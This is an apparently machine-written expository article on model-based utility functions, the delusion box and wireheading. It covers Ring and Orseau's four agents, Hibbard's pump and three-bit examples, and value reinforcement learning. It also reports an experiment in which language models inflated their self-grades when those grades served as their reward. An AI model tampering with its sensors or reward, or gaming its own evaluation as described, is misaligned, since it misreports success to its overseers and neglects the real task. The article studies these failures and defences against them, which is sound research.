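# Model-based utility functions and the motive to keep and extend observation

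## Agents, utility functions and the delusion box

A model-based utility function scores outcomes in the world as an artificial agent's own learned model describes it. More commonly, a utility function scores the agent's sensor readings, which often include a reward, a number that represents how well the agent is doing. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) raised the problem that an agent that can rewrite its own sensor readings may well do so and neglect the world. Bill Hibbard (2012) proposed model-based utility functions as the answer in *Model-based Utility Functions*.

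A model-based utility function also gives an agent a motive to keep its sensors working, because the agent's score depends on the state of the world, which it has to infer from sensor data. This argument belongs to the mathematical theory of rational agents, which studies idealised decision-makers, some of whose calculations no computer could carry out.

### Actions, observations and value

At each time step $t$, the agent sends the environment an action $a_t$ from a finite set $A$ and then receives an observation $o_t$ from a finite set $O$. An observation may be a single bit or everything a robot's cameras and microphones pick up in a second. The history $h = (a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_t, o_t)$ is the record of the exchange so far, and $|h|$ is the number of steps in it. We write $ha$ for the history $h$ followed by the action $a$, and $hao$ for $h$ followed by $a$ and then the observation $o$.

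The agent also has an environment model, which gives a probability $\rho(o \mid ha)$ to each observation that might follow an action. Hibbard (2015) gives an example in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book that restates the theory for a wider readership. If the action is driving down a certain street and the observation is seeing Bud's Diner on the right, then $\rho(o \mid ha)$ is the probability of seeing the diner there, given everything that has happened before.

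A utility function $u(h)$ assigns each history a number between 0 and 1. The agent seldom knows which history an action will lead to, so it compares actions by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The book gives the example of a robot police officer who sees a hitman aim at a victim. The utilities range from 0 (both shot dead) to 1 (nobody shot), and the victim's fate affects the utility more than the hitman's. With the probabilities in the example, shooting at the hitman has an expected value of 0.764 and holding fire has 0.36, so the robot shoots.

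Utility arrives at every step, so the agent needs some way of weighing later steps against earlier ones. The usual choice is geometric discounting, in which the agent multiplies utility by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a utility of 1 ten steps ahead counts for about 0.35 now. Probability and discounting together give a pair of equations, each of which calls on the other:

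$$v(h) = u(h) + \gamma \max_{a \in A} v(ha)$$

$$v(ha) = \sum_{o \in O} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(hao)$$

Here $v(h)$ is the value of having arrived at history $h$. It equals the utility of that history plus the discounted value of the best available action. The value of having just taken action $a$, before the next observation arrives, is $v(ha)$, which averages over the possible observations, each weighted by its probability. The calculation therefore alternates between a maximum over actions and an average over observations. The agent takes whichever action has the highest $v(ha)$. Even with only two actions and two observations, looking ten steps ahead means comparing about a million histories.

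The best-known agent of this type is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. It treats every computer program that could be generating its observations as a candidate for the true environment, and gives a program $q$ of length $|q|$ the prior weight $2^{-|q|}$, so simpler worlds start out more likely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward under that prior. AIXI is not computable, so it serves as a limiting case to reason about.

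Hutter's original agent maximises reward. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extended it to a wide class of utility functions over histories, provided the utility function is continuous (roughly, that what happens in the very distant future makes very little difference). In their example of what goes wrong without continuity, an environment gives a single reward of $1 - 1/t$, where $t$ is the first step at which the agent takes a certain action. Without discounting, the agent should take the action at some point, but waiting one more step is always better, so no best policy exists.

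### Ends, means and the dogs in the kitchen

Whatever the utility function scores has final value for the agent, and anything else has at most instrumental value. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) state a two-part test for reward-maximising agents: an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. Hibbard prefers the term "instrumental actions" because "goal" and "drive" suggest a motive that could compete with the utility function. A utility-maximising agent lies, spies or cleans its camera lens only when doing so raises expected utility. If its motive to observe is purely instrumental, it will have that motive only when observing raises expected utility.

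Reward-maximisers also have a motive to keep and extend observation. AIXI begins with great uncertainty about its environment, and *From AGI to ASI* points out that actions that reduce this uncertainty tend to bring more reward later, so AIXI has reason to explore even without a special bonus for exploration. Both reward-maximisers and model-based agents therefore seek information, but they differ when they can choose between an accurate observation and one that makes things look better than they are.

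Hibbard introduces model-based utility functions with the example of his dogs. He can't see them but is confident that they are in the kitchen, and because he can't hear them, he believes that they are resting. He cares about their happiness and judges that they are reasonably happy. He bases this judgement on a mental model built from earlier sights and sounds.

An observation-based utility function would have to score what he sees and hears, so a good recording of contented dogs would get the highest score. A model-based utility function scores the dogs in the model, averaging over the states they might be in. The recording adds nothing to this score because he knows that he pressed the button. His own example is watching a film on television in the evening. The film deludes his eyes and ears, but he uses it to update only his picture of make-believe worlds, not his picture of the real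 one.

That knowledge of having pressed the button corresponds formally to the actions in an agent's history. Both kinds of utility function take a history and return a number, but a model-based function must use the actions as well as the observations, because the agent learns its model from both. The sight of a happy dog is evidence of different things depending on whether the agent walked to the kitchen or switched on a recording, and only the record of actions distinguishes the two cases.

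In principle, the model adds no expressive power. Everitt and colleagues observe that an agent's belief cannot contain more information than the history behind it, so a suitable function of the whole history could capture any task that a function of beliefs can. The model is convenient, though, because it condenses a long history, and a designer who cares about dogs can look for dogs in it. It also has to be accurate, because no choice of utility function protects an agent from a mistaken model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) imagines mistaking a pistol on a table for a hair dryer and killing himself when he tries to dry his hair with it.

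### Wireheading

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put wires into the brains of rats and gave the rats a lever that sent current through the wire. When the wire was in certain places, the rats worked hard to press the lever. In later experiments, rats chose stimulation of the brain's reward centre over food, to the point of starvation. The corresponding failure in machines is now called wireheading. An agent wireheads when it raises its reward signal, or whatever serves as one, without bringing about what its designers meant the signal to measure.

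Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, class wireheading as a special case of reward hacking. In the ordinary case, the agent exploits a scoring rule that works as designed but was designed to measure the wrong thing. A wireheading agent interferes with the measurement itself. A better scoring rule can fix the ordinary case, but it doesn't help when the agent controls the rule's inputs.

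### The delusion box and the four agents

Ring and Orseau turned wireheading into a thought experiment that also covers agents without a reward signal. They divide the environment into an inner environment, which is the world proper, and a delusion box, which sits between that world and the agent's sensors. Each action has two parts, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$, where $d_t$ is a program for the box to run and $a^e_t$ is an ordinary action sent to the inner environment. The box applies the program to the inner environment's observation, $o^e_t$, and the agent receives the result, $o_t$. At the start the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have this structure, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to become as confident of the box's existence as the argument requires.

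The delusion box stands for any means by which a machine could tamper with its own inputs. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver and can make itself appear to have arrived without moving. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models the box as a single function from the reward the world provides to the reward the agent observes. A reward sensor stuck at 1 is then a function that returns 1 for every input.

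Ring and Orseau consider four agents with access to the box. All four choose actions by the value equations above, but with the fixed factor $\gamma$ replaced by a horizon function, which sets the weight of each future step. The agents differ only in their utility and horizon functions.

| Agent | Utility of a history | Future steps that count | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the latest reward, from 0 to 1 | all steps up to a fixed limit, equally | yes |
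| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step where the observations meet the goal, otherwise 0; at most once | all steps, with the weight halving each time | yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted its next observation correctly, otherwise 0 | all steps up to a fixed limit, equally | yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$, which is higher the less probable the history | a single step at a fixed distance | not consistently |

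The reinforcement-learning agent's choice is a bet on whether the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward per step it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. We assume $\bar r$ is below the maximum of 1. Both options run for the same number of steps, so we can measure value as average reward per step.

Suppose the agent tries to use the box. If the box exists, the agent programs it to report a reward of 1 at every step. If the box doesn't exist, the agent gets 0 at worst. So

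$$v(\text{use}) \ge P \cdot 1 + (1-P) \cdot 0 = P.$$

Now suppose it leaves the box alone. If the box exists, the agent earns $\bar r$. If not, allow it the most it could possibly earn, which is 1. So

$$v(\text{leave}) \le P\,\bar r + (1-P) \cdot 1 = 1 - P(1-\bar r).$$

Using the box is certainly better once the lower bound on using it exceeds the upper bound on leaving it, that is, once $P > 1 - P(1-\bar r)$. Moving the terms in $P$ to one side gives $P(2-\bar r) > 1$, and therefore

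$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that expects no reward from honest work switches to the box by the time it is 50% sure that the box exists. With $\bar r = 0.5$ the threshold is about 67%, and with $\bar r = 0.9$ about 91%. The threshold rises with the reward expected from honest work, but stays below certainty as long as that reward is below the maximum. The agent may switch before reaching these thresholds, because the derivation assumes the worst about using the box and the best about not using it. The derivation doesn't depend on how the agent arrives at its probabilities, so, as Hibbard notes, the result isn't specific to AIXI.

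The argument depends on exploration to raise $P$ and on there being no penalty for using the box. Africa and Ting proved a version with no uncertainty about the box. They assume a tampering action is available in every state and always yields an observed reward of 1, while honest actions yield at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$. Tampering forever is then worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, while acting honestly once and behaving optimally afterwards is worth at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, whatever the discount factor. Setting $P = 1$ in the inequalities above gives the same margin, with $\bar r$ in place of $r_{\text{task}}$.

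It is easy to build a world where an agent chooses to delude itself. *AIXIjs* (2017), a browser demonstration of agents in the AIXI family, includes a grid with one tile that lets an agent modify its own sensors. Every later observation then carries the largest safe number in JavaScript, around $10^{16}$. The designers intended this number to outweigh ordinary rewards, so the demonstration illustrates the argument without testing it.

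Africa and Ting also ran an experiment in which they trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own work. When the grade served as the reward, Llama's reward for writing summaries rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. Training on an external score brought accuracy to about 0.20. Some of the grade inflation occurred even without the incentive. On summaries, self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it. Mistral kept 0.75 accuracy on single-digit arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can use the delusion box and still do the task. Neither model had to discover the box, because the grade was one of its two outputs.

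The goal-seeking agent needs far less confidence than the reward learner to switch to the box. Its goal is a condition on its observations, and the box can directly produce a shortest string of observations that satisfies it. Suppose faking success takes $f$ steps and achieving the goal without the box takes $l$. Because the weight of success halves with every step, the box is worth at least $P \cdot 2^{-f}$, compared with $2^{-l}$ for working without it. The agent therefore switches once $P > 2^{f-l}$, if not sooner. If faking success takes three steps and achieving it takes ten, any probability above 1 in 128 is enough.

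The prediction-seeking agent has an even clearer reason to use the delusion box. The world is complicated, so the agent makes errors in predicting it. It can program the box to send it completely regular observations, and from then on it predicts every one correctly.

The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, gains utility as its history becomes less probable, that is, as its observations rule out more of the worlds it thought possible. Observations from a program the agent wrote itself can't rule out much, so the agent turns back to the inner environment, where it still has something to learn. Ring and Orseau argue this for an idealised version with full knowledge of its environment and expect the learning version to behave similarly. Hibbard's later book adds the condition that the box must not be able to generate random output, because a box with a fair coin inside could supply improbable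 histories forever. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) finds a related weakness in agents that seek entropy, which noise distracts from telling one environment from another. It compares them with an information-seeking agent that maximises what it expects to learn about which environment it is in.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This is hard to accept as a general solution because such an agent observes for the sake of observing, while people mostly build machines to do something other than observe. Hibbard wanted an approach that would work for a variety of purposes, with observation as a means to achieve them.

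Using the box need not make an agent blind, either. The reinforcement-learning agent overwrites only the reward and can let the rest of the observation through, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations they get from the world. A reward learner can therefore have reason to keep its camera working, for instance to see threats to its own code, even while it falsifies its reward. Everitt and colleagues note that when the agent and the reward function share one observation, the agent's need for information gives it some reason not to tamper with that observation. This reason disappears when the reward function has its own input.

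Hibbard remarks that the arguments about the three agents that use the box are not complete proofs, though Ring and Orseau wrote them formally. Ring and Orseau themselves call most of their results "statements" and "arguments". The result for the reward learner seems the most secure, since Africa and Ting's lemma proves it for a box that certainly exists. The claim about the knowledge-seeking agent rests on an argument about an idealised agent, which Ring and Orseau only expect to extend to one that learns.

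Hibbard countered that an agent whose utility depends on the modelled state of the world has a reason to keep its sensors accurate, because false observations deprive it of information it needs to act well. He supported this claim with two worked examples but no general proof. He suggested that the same reasoning may also give the agent a motive to improve its sensors.

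## How utility is computed from a learned model

Whether an agent has reason to keep its sensors accurate depends on how it computes utility from its history. In Hibbard's procedure, the agent picks the program that best explains its history and works out which hidden states that program has probably gone through. It then finds the part of the program that fits the designer's description of what matters, and averages the utility over those hidden states.

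### From a history to a utility

AIXI keeps every program that is consistent with its history, whereas Hibbard's agent keeps only one. The candidates are programs with a fixed amount of memory that can make random choices. Each program $q$ gives the history a probability $P(h \mid q)$, which is the probability that $q$ responds to the actions in $h$ with the observations in $h$. By Bayes' theorem, the most probable program given the history is

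$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_{q}\, P(h \mid q)\, 2^{-|q|}.$$

The factor $2^{-|q|}$ is AIXI's prior weight. Each extra bit of program length halves it, so a program one bit longer than another is chosen over it only if it makes the history more than twice as probable.

Two small programs in Hibbard's book can illustrate the procedure. The agent takes action $a$ twice and then action $b$, and observes 1, 0 and 1. One program has no hidden state and produces a 1 with probability 0.8 whatever the agent does, so it gives this history a probability of $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.128$.

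The other program has a hidden state, which we can think of as a pump that is either running or idle. The pump starts idle, and only these transitions matter for the history:

| Pump before | Switch | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | $a$ | pump starts, hum | 0.5 |
| idle | $a$ | pump stays idle, hum from elsewhere | 0.3 |
| idle | $a$ | pump stays idle, silence | 0.2 |
| running | $a$ | pump stops, silence | 1 |
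| idle | $b$ | pump starts, hum | 0.4 |

Two sequences of hidden states fit what the agent heard. Either the pump started at the first press, stopped at the second and started again at the third, with probability $0.5 \times 1 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, or it started only at the third, with probability $0.3 \times 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.024$. These probabilities add up to 0.224.

That is 1.75 times what the simpler program gives, which is too little to offset even one extra bit of length. A program that includes a pump is surely more than one bit longer, so after three steps the agent should believe that there is no pump. If the pump is real, the ratio will tend to grow as the history gets longer while the penalty for length stays the same, so the pump program will eventually become the more probable one.

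Suppose earlier experience has already shown that the pump model is correct. Straight after the first hum, the probability that the pump was running after the first press was $0.5/0.8$, or 62.5%. The silence that followed raised it to $0.2/0.224$, or about 89%, because a running pump always stops when the agent presses $a$, whereas pressing $a$ with the pump idle usually produces a hum. Later observations can therefore change the probabilities the agent assigns to earlier states.

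The last step is the average. If $z$ is a sequence of hidden states and $u_q(h,z)$ is the utility of the history when the hidden states were $z$, then

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z), \qquad q = \lambda(h).$$

A designer who wants the pump to run might score each sequence by the share of steps on which the pump ran. That share is 2/3 for the more likely sequence and 1/3 for the other, so $u(h) = 0.893 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.107 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.63$. A function that scored the share of steps on which the agent heard a hum would give 0.67, or 1 if the agent played itself a recorded hum at every step.

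In 2012 Hibbard knew of no algorithm for finding the best program and suggested searching only up to a certain length. Hibbard's book shows that a limited search is enough. A program that lists the observations gives the history a probability of 1, so if that program is $n$ bits long, no program longer than $n$ bits can be better. The agent therefore has a finite number of programs to try, although the number grows exponentially with the length of the history.

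The winner need not be the true program. When the true program generates the history, a given rival that is $k$ bits longer has at most a $2^{-k}$ chance of beating it, or 1 in 1,024 for ten bits. No such limit applies to shorter rivals. A shorter program that gives every history the same probability as the true one always beats the true one, even if its hidden states are different.

### Matching a description to the model

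The designer can't write a utility function about the pump variable until the agent has learned a program that contains it. The utility function therefore starts out as a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". Hibbard allows a specification to include almost anything, such as a name and address, a physical description, photographs, recordings or tables of numbers. He assumes that some algorithm can match all this to structures in the learned model, and points to research on recognising people and objects. This leaves out a difficult step, because the agent has to recognise John Smith among the variables of a program it wrote itself, whereas a face recogniser works on images, which are observations.

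How much of this the designer needs depends on how much is known in advance:

- If the designer knows the environment completely, as in chess, the model and the utility function can both be in place from the start.
- If the designer knows something about the environment but it is too complex to program in advance, as with the physical world, the utility function needs specifications.
- If the designer knows nothing about the environment, a model-based utility function is impossible.

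Hibbard argues that a designer who knows nothing about the environment can't choose a sensible goal in terms of observations either. Using a reward signal doesn't avoid this problem, because the designer must already know a good deal about the environment to know that the signal accurately indicates what the agent should do.

If a specification matches nothing in the model, the agent either fails or keeps learning in case a match appears. A specification may also match several things. In the first of Hibbard's example worlds, the utility function refers to the one variable that the sensors don't show, so a model with two such variables would contain two matches. Hibbard assumes that the match is unique, leaves the designer to get that assumption right, and gives no rule for choosing between matches. The agent shouldn't choose by expected utility, because it would pick whichever match was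 easiest to satisfy.

At the start the agent has no model to match anything to, so Hibbard gives it a training utility function that makes it learn about its environment until time step $M$, when the model-based function takes over. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking function would work for training. A designer with experience of similar environments can choose $M$, or the agent can set it by checking how well its model predicts. In many real settings the agent should keep learning after $M$, which requires mixing the two functions or alternating between them. Before $M$, the agent observes because the training function makes learning valuable in itself, and only afterwards can its motive to observe come from the state of the world.

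Hibbard's book also proposes using two agents for safety. The first learns the model and takes no actions in the world. Its history must still include actions, so many simpler agents, each talking to a single person, supply them. The second agent then acts using the model the first reported.

### Which model scores an imagined future

To choose an action, the agent has to score histories that haven't happened yet. It could score each of them with the model it has now or with the model it would have learned by then. Hibbard's 2012 formula, read literally, uses the later model, because it derives the model from the same history that it scores. His examples, however, score every future with the model that the agent has at the end of training. Hibbard's book removes the ambiguity by writing $h_m$ for the history up to the present and using $q_m = \lambda(h_m)$ both to predict and to score every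 history $h'$ that extends it:

$$u(h') = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h', q_m)\, u_{q_m}(h', z).$$

An agent that scored the future with its later models could raise its score by influencing what those models become. Suppose the pump is broken in its present model, which is three times as probable as a rival model in which the pump works. A gauge shows green with probability 0.8 if the pump works and 0.2 if it is broken. One green reading therefore changes the odds of the rival against the present model from 1:3 to 4:3. The agent must either read the gauge or attempt a repair that succeeds one time in ten and produces no new evidence.

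If the agent computes utility with its later model, reading the gauge is worth 0.2, because the agent expects a green reading with that probability and will then count the pump as working. The repair is worth only 0.1. The agent does even better by reading the gauge until green readings outnumber red ones, which eventually happens with probability 0.25, and then never reading it again, because another red reading would bring back the old model. If the agent computes utility with its present model instead, reading the gauge doesn't make the pump more likely to work, so the agent attempts the repair.

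The agent deludes itself by choosing when to stop looking, even though the gauge is accurate throughout. The wrong choice of scoring model can therefore turn a motive to observe into a motive not to. This happens partly because the agent keeps only one program. If it used both models for prediction and scoring, weighted by their probabilities, it would expect to be, on average, exactly as confident in the pump after the reading as before.

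Everitt and colleagues reach the same rule for agents that reward themselves according to their beliefs. Such an agent must use its current beliefs about future states, not its future beliefs. They compare a plan for collecting diamonds with a plan for altering the agent's beliefs about how many it has. According to the agent's current beliefs, the second plan would not collect any diamonds.

Hibbard uses a similar device when people's ratings determine the utility. If the people of the future rate the future, the agent can increase its utility by altering them. He therefore has the agent use its model of each person as they are now to predict how they would rate that future.

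Fixing one program also removes the agent's reason to find out whether a rival is better, because the agent plans as if that program were certainly true. In the gauge example, a sensible agent might check the gauge before starting the repair, but this one has no reason to. It has reason to observe only where the model itself leaves something uncertain, such as a hidden state or a chance event. Something other than the agent's planning therefore has to prompt the search for a better model. Hibbard's book makes relearning the model part of the agent's definition instead of an action it chooses, though the agent may have reason to block this arrangement.

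### Mistaken models

A model fixed at the present may already be wrong, just as a person may mistake a pistol for a hair dryer. Hibbard accepts that errors in the model cause errors in the utility function, and adds that they can cause failures far less subtle than wireheading. He proposes updating both the model and the utility function as the history and computing resources grow.

A mistaken model makes any agent plan badly, but in a model-based agent it also affects the computed utility. If a reward-maximiser wrongly believes that the pump is running, a low reward can still show that something is wrong. A model-based agent with the same belief assigns full utility until an observation makes it change the model.

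A utility function that depends on the modelled state of the world can still favour delusion, because the world includes the agent's sensors. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* constructs an example. The function takes the true reward for a state, passes it through the sensor as it is in that state, and scores the result. An agent with this function gets the most utility when its sensor is stuck at 1.

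To rule this out, the utility function must depend little or not at all on the condition of the sensors. If tampering can change the utility of a state by at most $\epsilon$, it can distort the value of an action by at most $\epsilon$. The agent can still value its sensors as a means of finding out about everything else. Separating the sensors from the rest of the world is difficult because, as Everitt and colleagues note, a learned model may have no clear boundary between them. A specification meant to match diamonds could instead match pictures of diamonds in front of the camera.

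### Ontological crises

Improving the model can cause a different problem, which de Blanc (2011) called an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology here is the set of states and objects in a model, and the crisis occurs when the agent replaces its ontology but its utility function still refers to the old one. De Blanc imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, its utility function no longer refers to anything in its model.

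De Blanc proposed translating the utility function from the agent's old model to its new one. A translation $\phi$ maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and the new state's utility is the average utility of those old states, weighted by probability. A second translation maps old states to new ones. A search program looks for the pair of translations that makes the two models match as closely as possible. Translating a state, applying an action in the other model and translating back should give about the same result as applying the action directly, and the two models should predict the same sensor readings.

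He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten searches, the left and right ends translated to the old left and right ends, the second and fourth places translated to the old second and third, and the middle place translated to each of those two with a probability of about one half. The right end keeps its utility of 1 and every other place gets 0, which is what most people would want.

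This goal is easy to translate because the sensors pick out the right end in both models. If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the same translation would give that place a utility of 1 and the middle place 0.503, so the agent would count standing in the middle as about half a success. By De Blanc's own figures, the middle place returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276 when translated to the old model and back, though he describes this round trip as close to the identity.

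He calls the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. It also requires the agent's possible actions and observations to stay the same, and he leaves open what to do when sensors are replaced. This gap is awkward for an agent that wants to extend its observation, because a new sensor changes the set of possible observations and will probably lead to a new model.

Hibbard's specifications partly address this problem. The agent can search its new model for a match to the original description instead of translating its old utility function. For example, it can still use a photograph to identify John Smith after it has abandoned classical physics. But this only works if the matching algorithm can handle a kind of model that its designer never saw. Everitt and colleagues suggest having people give feedback continually, so that a learned reward function can change along with the agent's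 representation of the world. This replaces one-off matching with supervision that must continue as long as the model keeps changing.

### Good predictions and bad utilities

Suppose the designer could assign utilities to the states of every possible program, so that the utility function would still apply after any change of model. If the world were at least as complex as the agent, the true program would not be among the candidates, and the agent would have to choose an approximation. It chooses based on how well a program predicts observations, but a program that predicts them well may be a poor approximation for judging utility.

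The clearest case is a shorter program that makes the same predictions. Hibbard's dogs, for example, are out of sight in the kitchen. A program might leave them out whenever he can't see or hear them and put them back when he opens the door. If that program were shorter and predicted his observations equally well, it would be chosen as the model, and the model would contain no dogs for him to care about while the door was shut.

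A program that left out the dog's hunger would usually predict less well, because a hungry dog behaves differently when the door opens. The agent in Hibbard's first example infers a hidden variable because it can't explain the pattern in its observations without one. The objection is therefore most serious for things that will never affect what the agent observes. The program might also record the hunger in a form that no specification would match. A designer could assume that small errors in the model cause only small errors in utility, but would have to defend that assumption for the utility function in question.

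More sensors would help here, because more of the world would then affect the agent's observations and so be included in its model. An agent that plans with a fixed model can't take this benefit into account.

### Learning the utility function, or rewarding beliefs

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* introduced value reinforcement learning, which does not require the utility function to be specified. The agent starts with a range of possible utility functions and treats the reward as evidence about which is the true one. It then tries to maximise the true utility, as best it can judge, instead of the reward.

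On its own this doesn't prevent wireheading. In one example, a chess-playing agent considers two utility functions. Both give a neutral position 0, but one gives a lost position $-1$ and the other gives it $+1$. The agent believes with probability 2/3 that losing is bad. If it is free to tamper, it loses on purpose and fixes its reward sensor at 1. A reward of 1 for a lost position is possible only if losing is good, so the agent becomes certain that losing is good and credits itself with a utility of 1. As with the gauge, the agent gains by steering its own later beliefs, but here the beliefs are about what is valuable.

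The remedy is to restrict the agent's actions. For each state $s$ that an action might lead to, the agent compares two probabilities of observing a reward $r$. Its model of the world, including its sensors, gives $B(r \mid s)$, and its beliefs about the utility function give $C(r \mid s)$. It may take the action only if the two are equal for every $r$ in every such state. In the lost position, a sensor stuck at 1 makes a reward of 1 certain, but the agent's beliefs about utility give that reward a probability of 1/3, so the restriction rules out tampering with the sensor. Losing with a working sensor is worth $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, and the agent prefers the neutral position.

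*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* also lists a sensor stuck at 0 and a sensor that swaps 1 and $-1$ as permitted forms of tampering in the lost position, but its own definition permits neither. The stuck sensor makes a reward of 0 certain, although the agent's beliefs about utility rule that reward out. The swapping sensor exchanges the probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The agent chooses the neutral position whether or not these forms of tampering are permitted.

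Under the restriction, the value of an action simplifies to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s),$$

where $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$ and $C(u)$ is the agent's present belief in utility function $u$. The observed reward has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by falsifying it. In a simulation with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions, an ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a sensor that showed the highest reward, while the restricted agent chose among permitted actions, which under most settings left the sensor honest. The designer has to make the two sets of beliefs agree to begin with, and in the simulation this took two states in which the sensor was known to be sound.

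The formula also gives the agent no reason to keep its sensor working. In the neutral position both utility functions give 0, so the restriction permits a sensor stuck at 0, and the agent is indifferent between a stuck sensor and a working one. This may be because the agent takes only one action and receives one reward in this simple setting. Over many steps, an agent still unsure of the true utility function could use accurate rewards to choose better actions later, but *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* leaves the extension to many steps as an open question.

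Everitt and colleagues later applied Hibbard's idea to rewards. In their example, an agent on a grid earns reward for bringing diamonds to a goal area. The agent observes only the nine squares in and around its position, and its reward function takes only this view as input. Stepping on a certain square adds a fake diamond to the view, like a picture taped to the camera. An agent whose reward depends on the view gets the most reward by first exploring and memorising the way to the goal area, then covering its whole view with fake diamonds and walking there blind.

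If the reward depends instead on the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are, fake diamonds earn no reward. The agent infers the present state from its history, simulates each plan and adds up the rewards of the states it expects. A reward computed directly from the whole history could also exclude the fakes, but the designer would have to specify which sequences of actions and observations mean that a diamond is in the goal area.

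Everitt and colleagues analyse the incentives with a causal diagram. When rewards depend on beliefs, the camera can affect the reward only through the agent's later actions. The agent therefore has no reason to make the view look better than the world is, but it can still have reason to make the view more informative.

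## Two small worlds in which blinding the sensors costs utility

Hibbard's evidence that such an agent keeps its sensors accurate comes from two worlds small enough to work through by hand. Each contains three bits that change by simple, partly random rules, and the agent's actions don't affect them. The agent earns utility by matching one of the bits. It also has the simplest possible delusion box, a switch $b$ that, when on, makes the sensors show whatever the agent chooses instead of the world.

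### Three bits and a switch

Hibbard built the first world to share some features with real settings. Events are partly random, so even an agent with the true model needs observations to track what happens. The world is regular enough for those observations to help with prediction. The utility function also refers to something the sensors don't show.

The bits are $s$, $r$ and $v$, each either 0 or 1. They change as follows:

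$$s_t = \begin{cases} r_{t-1} \oplus v_{t-1} & \text{with probability } 0.99 \\ \text{the opposite value} & \text{with probability } 0.01 \end{cases} \qquad r_t = s_{t-1} \qquad v_t = r_{t-1}$$

The symbol $\oplus$ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. At each step the old $s$ moves into $r$, the old $r$ moves into $v$, and a new $s$ is computed from the old $r$ and $v$. The new $s$ is wrong once in a hundred steps on average.

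The agent has two sensors. With the switch off ($b_t = 0$), the first shows $o_t = s_t$ and the second shows $p_t = v_t$. With the switch on, they show values the agent chooses, $o_t = c_t$ and $p_t = d_t$. The last part of the agent's action is a guess, $a_t$. Utility is 1 at each step where $a_t = r_t$ and 0 otherwise.

Without errors, the bits repeat every seven steps:

| Step | $s$ (first sensor) | $r$ (to be matched) | $v$ (second sensor) |
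|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The eighth configuration, with all three bits at 0, stays the same until an error occurs. An error can also move the world into that configuration or to a different place in the cycle of seven.

The utility function specifies $r$ only as the environment variable that neither sensor shows, so the specification matches nothing unless the agent discovers $r$ during training. Two bits have only four configurations, too few to produce a cycle of seven, so the agent can infer a third bit. If it turns the switch on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually continues as if nothing had happened, so the memory of the cycle must lie outside the sensors. Hibbard wrote a program that tried 1,458 candidates for the shortest set of rules. Only the true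 rules fitted, and they appeared twice because the inputs to $\oplus$ can go in either order.

The agent therefore has to use the delusion box during training to learn what it does. Even then, Hibbard can't guarantee that it learns the right model. For example, the errors might coincide with certain guesses by chance, and the agent might conclude that its guesses cause them. He argues that such mistakes become very unlikely as training gets longer.

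### The argument for leaving the switch off

Because utility depends on a single hidden bit, the average over hidden states reduces to the probability that the guess is right:

$$u(h) = P(r_t = a_t \mid h)$$

If the agent considers 0 and 1 equally likely, its expected utility is 0.5 whichever it guesses. The more certain it is about $r$, the higher its expected utility. With the switch on, the sensors show only what the agent set them to show, so it misses any errors in $s$ and its estimates of $r$ get worse. The agent's model includes the effect of the switch, so it predicts this loss and leaves the switch off. This is Proposition 3 of Hibbard's 2012 paper, where Hibbard claims only that the estimates would be less accurate. In the book, where it is Proposition 6.1, he adds that the agent estimates $r$ correctly on 0.99 of steps with the switch off and on 0.5 of steps with it on.

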